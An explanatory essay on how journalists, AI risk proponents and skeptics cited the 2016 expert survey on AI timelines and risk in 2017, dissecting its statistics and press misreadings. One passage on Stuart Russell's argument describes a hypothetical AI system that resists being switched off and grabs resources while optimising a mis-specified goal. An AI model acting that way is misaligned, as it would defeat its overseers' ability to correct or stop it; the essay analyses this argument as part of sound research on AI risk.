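# How AI risk proponents and skeptics cited the 2016 expert survey in 2017

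## What the survey asked and which numbers could be quoted

In the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, conducted in May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers estimated how soon machines would outperform people and whether that would turn out well. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The team released the main results in a preprint on 24 May 2017 and published the journal version, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), in July 2018. Altmetric, a company that counts mentions of research in the press and on social media, ranked the preprint among the 100 most-discussed papers of 2017, according to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017*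 (2017).

People were already arguing about AI risk when the results came out. Risk proponents held that advanced AI could be catastrophic and deserved attention now. Skeptics thought the danger remote, overstated or too speculative to act on. Both sides could quote eminent researchers who agreed with them, but Grace (2017) pointed out in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that a good collection of quotations shows only that worry is no longer a fringe view, not how opinion is spread across the field. The survey put numbers on researchers' opinions. Writers could quote a 50% chance of human-level AI in 45 years to calm readers, a 10% chance within nine years to alarm them, or a 5% chance of disaster to do either.

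### Who ran it and who answered

The team ran the survey partly to inform policy, arguing that governments can't prepare for the effects of AI without some idea of when to expect them. They treated expert opinion as one source of evidence, alongside trends in hardware and in measured performance. They also wanted to improve on the questions in earlier surveys, which had used looser definitions of human-level AI. Grace and her colleagues suspected that the wording of such questions affected the answers, so they asked about human-level AI directly, asked about the automation of occupations, and asked people how far their own subfield had come in the time they had worked in it. Answers to the last question can be extrapolated to give a forecast.

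The survey's backers were not neutral in the AI risk debate. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project supported the work, and Grace and her coauthors thanked Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to start the debate, for inspiring it. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* (2017), Grace discussed respondents' complaints against people who worry about AI, and took some of the complaints to be aimed at "people like me". A reader who suspects leading questions can check the questionnaire, which is public.

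The team invited researchers who had published papers at two of the field's leading conferences in 2015, NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) responded.

A low response rate matters most if people with strong opinions are the ones who reply, and the team tried to reduce that risk. The survey was confidential, took about 12 minutes and paid respondents, and the invitation mentioned little more than progress in the field. Grace noted that people saw the question about human extinction only after starting the survey, and that three quarters of those who agreed to take it reached that question. The team also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 authors who had ignored the invitation. The two groups came from similar regions, but respondents had fewer citations (about 2,740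 on average, against 4,528), had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1), and included fewer women (5% against 10%). Grace and colleagues called these differences small, though the citation gap seems larger than that. They found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, so the gap probably didn't shift the forecast dates much. They acknowledged that nobody knows whether the people who ignored the invitation had different opinions.

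The respondents were experts in machine learning, which is only part of AI, though many headlines called them "AI experts". The difference seems not to matter for dates. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to a wider group, and the median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, against 2057 for the comparable median in the 2016 survey. There is no such check for the other questions. Most respondents were also not specialists in forecasting AI. Asked how much they had thought about when human-level AI would arrive, 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", and 33% answered "a little" or "very little".

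One more thing about the sample gets lost in almost every summary. Each person saw a random subset of the questions, so the 352 did not all answer everything. The group sizes printed beside the human-level AI curves add up to at most 224, depending on how the authors divided people, so the famous 45 years seems to rest on something over 200 forecasts. Each of the 32 narrow tasks in the survey, such as folding laundry or writing a pop song, went to between 24 and 52 people. The question about good and bad outcomes drew 355 answers. (That is three more than the official total, and the demographic comparison has 406 respondents. Presumably the team treated half-finished questionnaires differently in different places.)

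### When each result became public

Which numbers anyone could fairly quote depends partly on the date. The abstract of the 24 May 2017 preprint included the 45-year figure, a rounded 120 years for the automation of all jobs, dates for particular tasks and occupations, and the finding that Asian respondents expected all this much sooner than North Americans did. Readers could find the 5% figure only in the body of the paper or in a supplementary table.

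Two weeks later, on 8 June, Grace published the blog post *Some survey results!* (2017). She apologised for the delay, which she attributed to fear of making the results less newsworthy for academic publishers, and warned that further results, from a spreadsheet of 344 columns, would come out slowly. The post included her own reading of the safety answers and the simple medians for each way of asking about human-level AI, which she contrasted with "the complicated stuff in the paper". On 28 June she published the chart of individual opinions on whether human-level AI would be good or bad, with one column per person. AI Impacts put the full list of questions online the same month.

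The remaining results came in the autumn. On 25 September Grace reported how far respondents blamed public concern about AI on misunderstandings of the research. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 explained what they thought the misunderstandings were. The next day, in *When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?* (2017), she added forecasts that the team had held back for fourteen narrow tasks. The journal version, submitted in August 2017, added the comparison with Walsh but appeared too late for anyone to cite that year.

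So a reporter writing in the last week of May did nothing wrong by leaving out the simple medians, but a columnist writing in October had much less excuse for omitting them.

### What the questions meant

The survey's central term was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and added, "Think feasibility, not adoption." The timing question also told them to assume that science continues without major disruption, as AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows.

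Grace and her colleagues set a very demanding standard, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They modelled the question on a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked about machines that could do *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* human. If respondents read the new definition carefully, their dates should be later than those in earlier surveys.

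The related term "full automation of labor" refers to the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Here too the question was whether people could build such machines, regardless of whether employers would use them. Respondents who got this version first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a forecast for it, before giving one for all occupations together. Forecasts for every job came out far later than forecasts for every task. This is a large effect of wording, since machines able to do every task could presumably do every job.

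The team also split respondents between two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said how many years would pass before HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The last figure should have been 50, as it was in the questions about jobs; AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes the 40 to a typo.) A consistent forecaster's answers to both framings would lie on the same probability curve, but respondents gave later dates in the fixed-years framing. Because the forecasting literature had no clear guidance on which framing works better, the team averaged over both.

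### How the answers became single numbers

The "45 years" and the "5%" are different kinds of statistic, and much of the confusion in 2017 came from treating them as the same kind.

The 45 years comes from the aggregate forecast. Each respondent supplied three points, for example a 10% chance in 15 years, 50% in 40 and 90% in 100. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times), giving that person's probability of HLMI for every future year. Then they averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI within t years, and there are n people, the aggregate forecast is

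F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

and 45 years is the value of t at which F(t) reaches one half.

The median answer is a simpler thing. Put everybody's answers to one question in order and take the middle one.

An invented example shows how the median answer and the aggregate forecast can differ. Five researchers put the 50% point for HLMI at 10, 20, 30, 150 and 300 years from now, so the median answer is 30 years. The aggregate forecast instead averages the probabilities they give for each year. For 30 years out, they give 95%, 70%, 50%, 5% and 0%, which average 44%. For 40 years out, they give 98%, 84%, 60%, 7% and 1%, which average 50%. The aggregate forecast is therefore 40 years, ten years later than the median answer, because the two researchers who expect HLMI much later lower the average. Averaging the five dates themselves would give 102 years. Neither 40 nor 102 years is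 the 50% point of any researcher in the example.

The survey's aggregate forecasts differed from its median answers, partly because the aggregates mixed two framings of the question. The aggregate forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years, while the median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was 40. Grace turned the 40 into the year 2057, evidently counting from 2017, though the paper's own charts count from 2016. For full automation of labor, the aggregate forecast was 122 years, which appears as 120 in the abstract. The supplementary table gives a median of 100, and AI Impacts lists a median of 90. A careful writer could have quoted any of these four figures and cited a source.

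The figures on good and bad outcomes are median answers, calculated without curve-fitting. The team asked people to suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction). They then took the median for each outcome separately. If three people put 0%, 5% and 40% on the extremely bad outcome, the median would be 5%, although the mean would be 15%. Medians taken this way needn't add up to 100%, and the survey's five medians add up to 80%.

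The results that people could most easily lift out of the paper are these:

| Question | Headline result | Kind of figure | Some indication of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will HLMI exist? | 50% chance within 45 years; 10% chance within 9 years | Aggregate forecast | 50% date: 30 years for respondents who studied in Asia, 74 for North America |
| When will full automation of labor be feasible? | 50% chance within 122 years; 10% chance within 20 years | Aggregate forecast | 50% date: 104 years for Asia, 131 for Europe, 169 for North America |
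| How good or bad will HLMI be for humanity in the long run? | Extremely good 20%; on balance good 25%; neutral 20%; on balance bad 10%; extremely bad 5% | Median answer for each option | Grace charted the individual answers in June 2017 |
| Will machines be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI? | 10% chance | Median answer | Middle half of respondents: 1% to 25% |
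| Should society give AI safety research more priority? | 48% want more; 12% want less | Share of respondents | 41% chose "about the same as it is now" |

The table groups respondents by the region of their undergraduate university, which the team used as a stand-in for country of origin. Many in the Asian group were working outside Asia by the time of the survey.

The fourth row concerns what is often called an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise from human-level to vastly superhuman AI, driven by AI doing AI research. The median answer was a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. A separate question, easily confused with this one, asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer to that question was 20% within two years.

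AI safety research, in the last row, meant AI-related research aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI systems rather than at raising their capabilities. The examples respondents saw included making machine learning easier to interpret, formal verification, work on long-term existential risk, and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Somebody who wanted more interpretability research and no work on long-term existential risk could honestly have ticked "more". Adding up the rounded percentages in the paper's table gives 47% and 11% instead of 48% and 12%, and Grace used the 11% in her June post. The difference comes from rounding, so neither version should count as a mistake.

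### What makes a use of the survey fair

So many correct numbers from the survey are in circulation that quoting one accurately doesn't show that a writer used the survey fairly. That depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. Is the figure right? Rounding is fine, and so is either 40 or 45 years for HLMI, provided that the writer doesn't describe a median answer as the aggregate forecast or the reverse. Forty-five years from 2016 is 2061, so "around 2060" passes.

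2. Is the probability kept? An even chance of HLMI within 45 years leaves an even chance that it takes longer, and the same curve has a one-in-ten chance within nine. "Experts say AI will beat us at everything in 45 years" throws that away. In fairness to journalists, the authors did something similar themselves. Their abstract has researchers predicting that AI will translate languages by 2024 and drive trucks by 2027, without mentioning that these are the dates for a 50% chance.

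3. Is the question named? HLMI and full automation of labor have headline dates 77 years apart, so a writer who attaches the 45 years to "all jobs" has changed the answer. Feasibility matters here as well. A forecast that machines *could* do every job says nothing on whether anyone will have been replaced by then. And the 5% is conditional: it assumes that HLMI exists, and covers any outcome that the respondent would call extremely bad, of which extinction was only the example.

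4. Is the spread shown? A single date hides a lot of disagreement. The two countries with the most respondents were China and the United States, and their 50% dates were 28 and 76 years away. A news story can't reproduce the whole distribution, but it can tell readers in half a sentence that the experts were far apart.

5. Does the conclusion follow? The survey measured what researchers believed in mid-2016. To get from there to what will happen, one needs a reason to trust such beliefs, and Grace and colleagues were themselves careful on the point. They cited Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. On the other side they offered the regularity of long-run progress in many technologies, and the finding that pooled forecasts tend to beat a random individual's. To get from a date to what people should *do* about AI takes a further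 step, about costs and how long preparation takes, on which the timing answers are silent.

Some of these matter more than others. Leaving out the spread is the most common lapse and is usually forgivable in a short article, but dropping the probability or swapping the question misreports what the survey found. Risk proponents and skeptics differ most on the fifth question, because a writer can quote the survey accurately and still draw a conclusion that depends on three other premises.

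### What counts as a citation

No complete record exists of who cited the survey in 2017. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* is an annotated list of 23 outlets and blogs, from the BBC to a Finnish technology magazine, but its compilers said only that they knew of "at least 20". *Media*, the press page on Grace's website, has a similar list, labeled as abridged. By 15 November 2017, Altmetric had found 137 news stories, 4,708 tweets and 24 Facebook posts, according to NISO. The AI Impacts list therefore covers at most about a sixth of the news stories Altmetric found.

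The larger figure is also incomplete. Altmetric's *Attention sources update frequency and collection methods* describes a news count that uses a hand-picked set of sources and finds references through links and text-mining. Its Facebook count covers only public pages. If the company worked the same way in 2017, it could easily have missed an article that wrote "a survey of experts found" and neither linked to the paper nor named it. Speeches, podcasts and private briefings are even harder to trace. Statements about what "most" risk proponents or skeptics did with the survey are therefore guesses from a non-random sample, which probably leans towards English-language outlets and people whom AI Impacts already read.

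Someone cites the survey by naming it or its authors, linking to the paper, or repeating one of its results recognisably enough to trace. Many people in 2017 made claims that the survey bears on without doing any of these. When Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly that July over whether AI was dangerous, the forecasts may have favoured one side, but that doesn't show that either man had used them. A remark that human-level AI is "decades away" isn't enough either. People had been saying that for years before Grace and her colleagues sent out their invitations, so without a name, a link or a distinctive number there is no reason to think that the speaker got it from them.

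## How the press reported the survey

Grace's press page, *Media*, cites Altmetric's count of 137 news stories about the paper and says it came 16th in the company's ranking for 2017. The stories were not all independent, because some outlets reposted others' articles. The OECD Forum reposted the BBC's article, Business Insider reposted MIT Technology Review's, and Nigeria Today reposted one from the South African site 2OceansVibe. AI Impacts published an annotated list of coverage by 23 outlets and blogs, and described most of the pieces as summaries of the findings. The list is incomplete. For example, it omits The Economist, which Grace and colleagues name among the publications that covered the survey. But it includes many of the big outlets, with a line or two on what each one emphasised.

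Some secondhand reports contain errors that suggest their writers never opened the paper. Sandle's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything*, written for the news site Digital Journal, described the survey as a poll of researchers at Oxford and Yale, but those researchers ran it. InsideHook, a lifestyle site, dated the forecasts to 2015, presumably because the respondents had published at conferences that year. Nature World News' *AI to beat humans in 2060* (2017) named the Cornell University Library as the publisher, but the library only ran the website that hosted the preprint. None of these errors changes a forecast, but Sandle's readers would have thought the numbers came from two universities, when the respondents came from 43 countries.

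### What the headlines kept

Grace's press page gives the headlines of 23 pieces from 2017. Thirteen contain no date, and in most of those the publication promises to tell the reader when machines will overtake people, or when a robot will take the reader's job. Two have dates for something narrower, truck drivers and surgeons in ZDNet's and "your job" in The Register's. The remaining eight have a date for machines beating people at everything. TechRepublic and CTV News gave the odds, Yahoo wrote that AI "may" do it in 45 years, and the other five (New Scientist, Newsweek, the Daily Mail, Nature World News and the Finnish magazine Tekniikan Maailma) stated it without qualification.

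The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The wording of two can be compared closely with the paper: Alayna Treene's *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans* (Axios, 2017) and Cheyenne MacDonald's article for the Daily Mail, which a blog reposted in June 2017 as *AI will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years*. The table lists them with six others.

| Outlet | Headline | What the article told readers |
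|---|---|---|
| New Scientist | "AI will be able to beat us at everything by 2060, say experts" | Machines will have automated all jobs within 120 years (no odds); the 5% is less alarming |
| Newsweek | AI "Will Best Humans At Everything By 2060, Experts Say" | Many nearer dates; universal basic income as one possible response |
| Daily Mail | AI will outperform humans "in all tasks in just 45 years" | A 50% chance for each of the two main dates; "only 5 percent" for an extremely bad outcome |
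| BBC | "How long will it take for your job to be automated?" | The forecasts, set against what robots could do in 2017, such as folding clothes |
| The Register | "Your job might be automated within 120 years, AI experts reckon" | Both main dates, and how widely the estimates varied |
| TechRepublic | "50% chance AI will outperform humans in every job in 45 years" | A 50% chance for each main date; global catastrophe as a risk to guard against |
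| CTV News | "50/50 chance machines could beat humans at 'every task' in 45 years" | Dates for particular tasks; the chances of good and bad outcomes |
| Axios | "A timeline of when AI could outperform humans" | A 50% chance for each main date; potentially "catastrophic" risks |

CTV's is the best of these headlines. It has the odds, the right question, the right number of years, and a "could" that leaves open whether anyone will use the machines. TechRepublic's looks just as careful, but it attaches the 45 years to "every job". The survey's forecast for every job was 122 years, and AI Impacts' summary of the article shows that the writer knew this, because the 122 years appears among the closing takeaways too. So TechRepublic's readers had one date for AI exceeding people at all jobs and another, 77 years later, for AI automating all jobs, and would have had to work out the difference themselves.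 (In fairness, the respondents hadn't managed to keep the two dates together either.)

### How an even chance became a date

New Scientist's headline differs from the survey's data by several small changes, most of them harmless on their own. Grace and colleagues made the first change in their abstract, where they wrote that researchers "believe there is a 50% chance" of machines beating people at every task within 45 years. This wording leaves out two parts of the definition of HLMI, that the machines work unaided and cost less than people. It also makes an average of very different forecasts sound like a belief that researchers share.

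The next edit changed "within 45 years" to "by 2060", which is accurate enough as rounding but sounds firmer. New Scientist's headline then left out the 50%, so an even chance by 2060 became something AI "will be able to" do by 2060. The headline did keep "be able to", which limits the claim to what machines could do, and "say experts", which marks it as opinion. Newsweek kept the reference to experts but dropped "be able to", so it told readers that AI will beat people at everything by 2060.

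The headline left out the 50% chance that HLMI would take longer. Respondents who had studied in North America did not put the chance of HLMI at 50% until around 2090, so they would presumably have disagreed with the headline.

The headlines are partly defensible, because headline writers have very little room, most readers know that a forecast for 2060 is uncertain, and the odds often appear a few lines later. AI Business, for example, opened by saying that AI would beat humans at everything by 2060, in nearly the same words as New Scientist, and gave the 50% chance a few sentences later. Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, written for the online magazine Inverse, put "likely" before each early date, such as three years for machines to beat people at Angry Birds, and mentioned the wide range of forecasts. "Likely" is a bit strong for a 50% chance, but it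 does show readers that the forecast is a probability. Reporters also quoted people who doubted the whole exercise. TechFunnel quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University, who dismissed anything more than ten years out as "pure speculation", and Nature World News quoted his colleague Eleni Vasilaki, who saw little evidence that versatile, human-like AI was coming soon. MIT Technology Review added an objection to 40-year forecasts in general.

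Lack of room is a weak excuse, however, since Yahoo's "may" takes up three letters and CTV fitted in the actual odds. People also see headlines without the articles. Elon Musk was replying to New Scientist's post about the story when he said that 2030 to 2040 was more likely. On 6 June, in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a blogger at Utrecht University took the magazine to be reporting a plain prediction that AI would outperform humans on every task around 2060. The blogger disbelieved both this date and Musk's, because computers of the present kind would never, in the blogger's view, write good poems, do philosophy or show compassion. Somebody with that view would have disagreed with the survey's respondents anyway, but the disagreement was much smaller than the blogger supposed, because the respondents' average left an even chance that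 machines would still be failing at something in 2061.

Some outlets omitted even more of the forecast. Government Technology's *How soon will artificial intelligence beat humans at our own game?* gave the answer as "in about 45 years". In August, Fanatical Futurist (2017) ran a headline with both main dates and no odds for either. Business Insider published an article by Weller and Gould (2017), which the World Economic Forum reprinted as *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*. It gave 2051 as the year machines would surpass humans at all tasks and 2136 as the year for all jobs, again without odds. The 2136 date is 2016 plus the 120 years given in the abstract. The 2051 date is only 35 years after the survey and matches none of its headline results, so it may be a slip for 2061.

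### All human jobs within 120 years

Reporters left out the odds more often for the second main forecast than for the first, probably in part because of the abstract's wording. One sentence in the abstract gives a single "50% chance" for both forecasts, the automation of all tasks in 45 years and of all jobs in 120 years. Anyone who splits that sentence has to repeat the 50%, and many people didn't. According to Sandle, New Scientist reported that "all human jobs will be automated within the next 120 years", which he called the most dramatic prediction and "quite probable". Nature World News gave the odds for 2060 and then wrote that respondents also believed all jobs would be automated within 120 years. In July, the World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) likewise gave the 50% chance for the 45-year forecast but presented the 120-year forecast only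 as something respondents believed.

This mistake is bigger than the one about 2060 because the articles themselves, not only the headlines, present an even chance as a settled expectation. Respondents also estimated how long it would take for full automation of labor to become 90% likely, and the median answer was 200 years. A reporter who wanted to write that machines *will* be able to do every job by some date should have used that figure, which carried little risk of misstating the experts' opinion.

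Some writers conveyed the odds in only a few words. MacDonald gave the 45-year forecast with its 50% probability and introduced the 120-year one with "by the same likelihood". Treene repeated the percentage, and The Register used "might". TechFunnel's statement that it "could be 120 years" before AI takes over all jobs is also hedged, but it sounds like an upper limit on how long people have left. RTInsights' *When Machines Overtake Us* reported that "most experts" expected it to take nearly 125 years. But the 122-year figure comes from the aggregate forecast, which doesn't show what most respondents expected.

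Almost as many writers confused what machines could do with what they would actually be doing. ZDNet wrote in its headline that truck drivers would be "out of jobs by 2027", Weller and Gould told readers not to expect a human at the wheel of a big lorry by then, and Sandle wrote that robots would perform most surgery by 2053. Respondents had given these as the dates by which they thought there was an even chance that a machine *could* outperform the people now doing the job. The survey asked only about this ability, not whether a hospital would buy such a machine or a regulator would allow it. The 2OceansVibe article was an exception. According to AI Impacts, it noted that people might keep some jobs even though machines could do them.

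The Daily Mail's article shows another way that readers can come to credit a survey with claims it never contained. The article cites the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which had put the chance of automation at 83% for jobs paying under $20 an hour, 31% for better-paid ones and 4% for the best-paid. Those figures rest on a 2013 study by other Oxford researchers, who scored 702 occupations. MacDonald made the source clear, but the figures appear in the middle of a story about a different Oxford study. On 3 June the presenter Nick Abbot wrote up the survey for the radio station LBC. His post, LBC (2017), shares so many phrases with the Mail's article that he probably worked from it. He wrote, without giving a source, that the lowest earners were likely to lose their jobs first. Readers would naturally have attributed that claim to the survey, which did not cover pay.

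### "Only 5 percent"

The press mostly presented the survey's most alarming number, a 5% chance of a catastrophically bad outcome, as good news. AI Impacts noted that the media often mentioned this figure and "usually described [it] as low". MacDonald introduced it with "The news isn't all bad, though" and called it "only 5 percent". Sandle and Nature World News also wrote "only". According to AI Impacts, New Scientist found the figure less alarming than the likely upheaval in society, and Tekniikan Maailma treated it as good news and explained why AI might not be so dangerous, partly because any existing system can do only specific things.

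Describing the 5% median for a terrible outcome as "only" 5% was fair in comparison with the other outcomes. It was the smallest of the five medians, well below those for the two good outcomes, so a reporter could reasonably write that researchers thought good results more likely than terrible ones. But whether a probability is low also depends on what it is a probability of. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and respondents were not asked whether they found their own figure reassuring. RTInsights handled this better than the bigger outlets by calling the number "either reassuringly low or surprisingly high" and letting readers decide.

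Sandle and Nature World News both gave 5% as the chance of human extinction, but the survey question offered extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A respondent worried about permanent dictatorship could have given 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 0% to extinction. Several writers also presented an opinion as a finding. Grace's team had reported the median respondent's belief, assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists, but the Daily Mail said the researchers had "determined the probability". Abbot's post said "computer calculations" showed a 5% probability of a Terminator-style doomsday, and joked that this might be what the robots want people to think. The number actually came from researchers' answers to a questionnaire.

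Only a few outlets emphasised the risk instead. TechRepublic's third takeaway, as AI Impacts summarises it, was that AI could bring global catastrophe and that people should guard against it. Treene went further at Axios, leaving out the 5% and telling readers, as the "bottom line", that researchers expected HLMI in under 50 years, with potentially "catastrophic" risks "that must be prepared for". The word "catastrophic" comes from the paper, where Grace and colleagues wrote that respondents saw HLMI as likely to have positive outcomes "but catastrophic risks are possible". Treene left out the first half of that finding, which distorts the result about as much as writing "only" does, and probably more, since MacDonald's readers had the number and could make up their own minds.

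Axios also got a finding backwards. Its opening sentence presented it as a finding that AI systems would "rapidly" become superior to humans once they could do every task. The paper attributes that claim to "some authors", and the median respondent gave it a 10% chance of happening within two years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues summed up the answers as "possible but improbable". Treene then wrote that respondents from different regions disagreed about how fast and drastic an intelligence explosion would be, but the gap she quoted, 30 years against 74, was in their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive. She also applied a remark about the transition to self-driving vehicles, which would require new infrastructure and laws, to "a world run by AI machines". The article took the most care with the 50% figure but was among the least reliable on everything after it. Reporters were most accurate about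 results in the abstract, which didn't mention the intelligence explosion.

### The forecast about Go

In the week the preprint came out, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the world's top player of the board game Go by three games to none. MIT Technology Review compared this result with the survey's forecast about Go and reported that the experts had expected a win by about 2027 and were already wrong. InsideHook, crediting Wired, also wrote that researchers had predicted a win by 2027 and that it had "already happened last week".

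AlphaGo's victory in May 2017 was no evidence for or against the respondents' forecast about Go. They had been asked when AI would beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than those players had themselves, which was a question about whether a machine could learn as efficiently as a person. The question included the reason for this limit: AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, 2,000 times the perhaps 50,000 that the champion Lee Sedol had played in his life.

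The dates should also have made people suspicious. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey opened, and the question mentioned both by name. If the press version were right, 42 machine learning researchers would have predicted that something most of them had just watched happen was still years away. InsideHook obscures the problem by misdating the survey to 2015, when such a forecast would have made sense. It is also unclear where 2027 came from. The aggregate forecast for the Go question was 17.6 years, which would be 2033 or 2034. The abstract gives 2027 for truck driving, and someone may have confused the two.

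The error was easy to believe because progress in Go had surprised researchers, although this survey did not show that. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) reported that most AI researchers had expected it to take close to a decade for a program to beat some of the world's best players. Anyone who remembered that would have found a forecast of 2027 plausible. The condition about training was in a supplementary table at the back of the paper, but Liam Tung of ZDNet found it. According to AI Impacts, he gave the case special emphasis, explaining that AlphaGo had played far more games than any human opponent and that the survey had assumed equal practice.

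The misreading did more harm than a wrong date for lorries would have, because it looked like a test of the forecasters. MIT Technology Review used it to show that experts are fallible, which suggests giving their other dates less weight. According to AI Impacts, Human Cusp, a blog about superintelligent AI, also used the Go case to argue that AI had overtaken people much faster than researchers predicted. A reader of that post would have expected everything else on the list to arrive early too.

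## How risk proponents used the survey

Before the survey, people who wanted to show that AI researchers took the danger seriously had to name some who did. Scott Alexander tried this in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He complained that news stories reported the fears of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, quoted the same couple of dismissive researchers, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, and went no further. So he listed AI researchers who had raised the issue themselves. But anyone can answer a list of names with another list, as Alexander himself was doing.

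Risk proponents could use the survey to make a better argument. The respondents were machine learning researchers who had published at the field's main conferences, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Seventy percent agreed that a standard argument for concern, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described at least a moderately important problem. Their average forecast put the chance of HLMI within nine years at 10%, and they disagreed so much about dates that nobody could cite expert opinion to rule out early arrival. Proponents could therefore argue that anyone who calls the worry ignorant has to explain why so many of the people who build these systems partly share it.

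Katja Grace and Alexander each published most of this argument on 8 June 2017, and both attached reservations to it.

### Grace's own commentary

In her post that day, Grace reported "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". As evidence, she noted that two thirds of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would be extremely bad, and nearly half wanted more safety research. She thought the survey confirmed a recent impression that AI risk had become a mainstream concern among researchers, which public statements alone couldn't establish.

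Her claim about premises is well supported. Russell's argument, as respondents read it, starts from a system that is very good at choosing actions to achieve a goal. The system doesn't need to be conscious or malicious. People may fail to specify a goal that matches human values, and a capable enough system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. A system that optimises some things and ignores others will also often push the ignored ones to extreme values, which is bad if people care about them. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Most respondents thought Russell had described a real problem.

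The word "conclusions" is harder to defend. AI safety arguments usually conclude that more people should work on the problem now, but only a third of respondents rated that work at least as valuable as other work in the field. More respondents, though still slightly less than half, wanted more safety research in general.

Grace wrote that it is "worthy of special note" when a group of scientists guesses that a project they are familiar with has a 5% chance of ending in something close to human extinction. In the same sentence, she allowed that this might not be very surprising and "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something".

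She didn't describe the misuse, but it is easy to imagine. Someone who thought an extremely bad outcome was very unlikely but possible might have typed 5 because it is a small round number, and been just as content with 1 or 0.5. People rarely practice telling such probabilities apart, but a tenfold difference in the chance of extinction matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

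Her caveat weakens the 5% figure more than it weakens the argument. If the median answer is 5%, at least half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, so they did not treat it as negligible. That is a safer claim than "scientists have found a 5% risk", and it's enough to answer anyone who says only outsiders worry.

On 28 June, Grace published her chart of individual answers and guessed that they came from a reasonable sample of the people publishing in good venues. She also warned that pessimistic respondents do not necessarily support safety research, since someone who expects disaster may think the situation is hopeless.

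She also reported less alarming results. The first finding on her 8 June list was that forecasts had become later. Earlier surveys had put the median date for something like HLMI between 2035 and 2050, against 2057 for the most similar question in hers. This surprised her given the progress in machine learning since then, though she thought the stricter definition of HLMI explained some of the difference. Introducing an interview with her in August 2018, *How well can we actually predict the future?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) reported that she considered such expert guesses only weak evidence. That fits with what she wrote in 2017, because she had mostly used the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, and it is much better evidence of that than of what AI will do.

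### Scott Alexander's article

Alexander went through the paper almost question by question for Slate Star Codex. He was more skeptical about timing than most of the press. He gave the 50% date for HLMI as 2062 but called it misleading, because the answer to a nearly identical question about all occupations was 2139. He argued that such a large gap makes it hard to say that AI experts have a strong opinion. He said they contradicted each other and "quite often themselves".

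Grace and colleagues put the question about all occupations to a separate subset of respondents, so the gap between its answers and the 2062 date shows that researchers as a group answer very differently depending on the wording, not that any individual contradicted themselves. A typical respondent would presumably have given a much later date if asked about all occupations instead. That is still a good reason to distrust 2062, and Alexander drew a sensible lesson from it: "be less certain about this kind of thing."

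Alexander aimed this lesson at people who say that no serious AI researcher sees any chance of human-level AI before 2050. He replied that a few dozen respondents were completely sure it would arrive before then. He can't have counted them from the paper, whose chart shows only a random subset of individuals, each as a smooth curve fitted to three answers. But he didn't need the extreme cases, because the typical respondent also disagreed with the people he was criticising. According to the medians that Grace published the same day, the typical respondent asked about fixed years put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 20 years and 30% within 40.

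His boldest claim was that anyone who denied that real AI researchers believed in safety research was "now just empirically wrong". He based this on the 47% of respondents who wanted society to give it more priority, compared with only 11% who wanted less. The claim is literally true, and he immediately added that he couldn't yet say a majority wanted more of it. But the survey defined safety research so broadly that its results don't refute people who are skeptical only of work on superintelligence.

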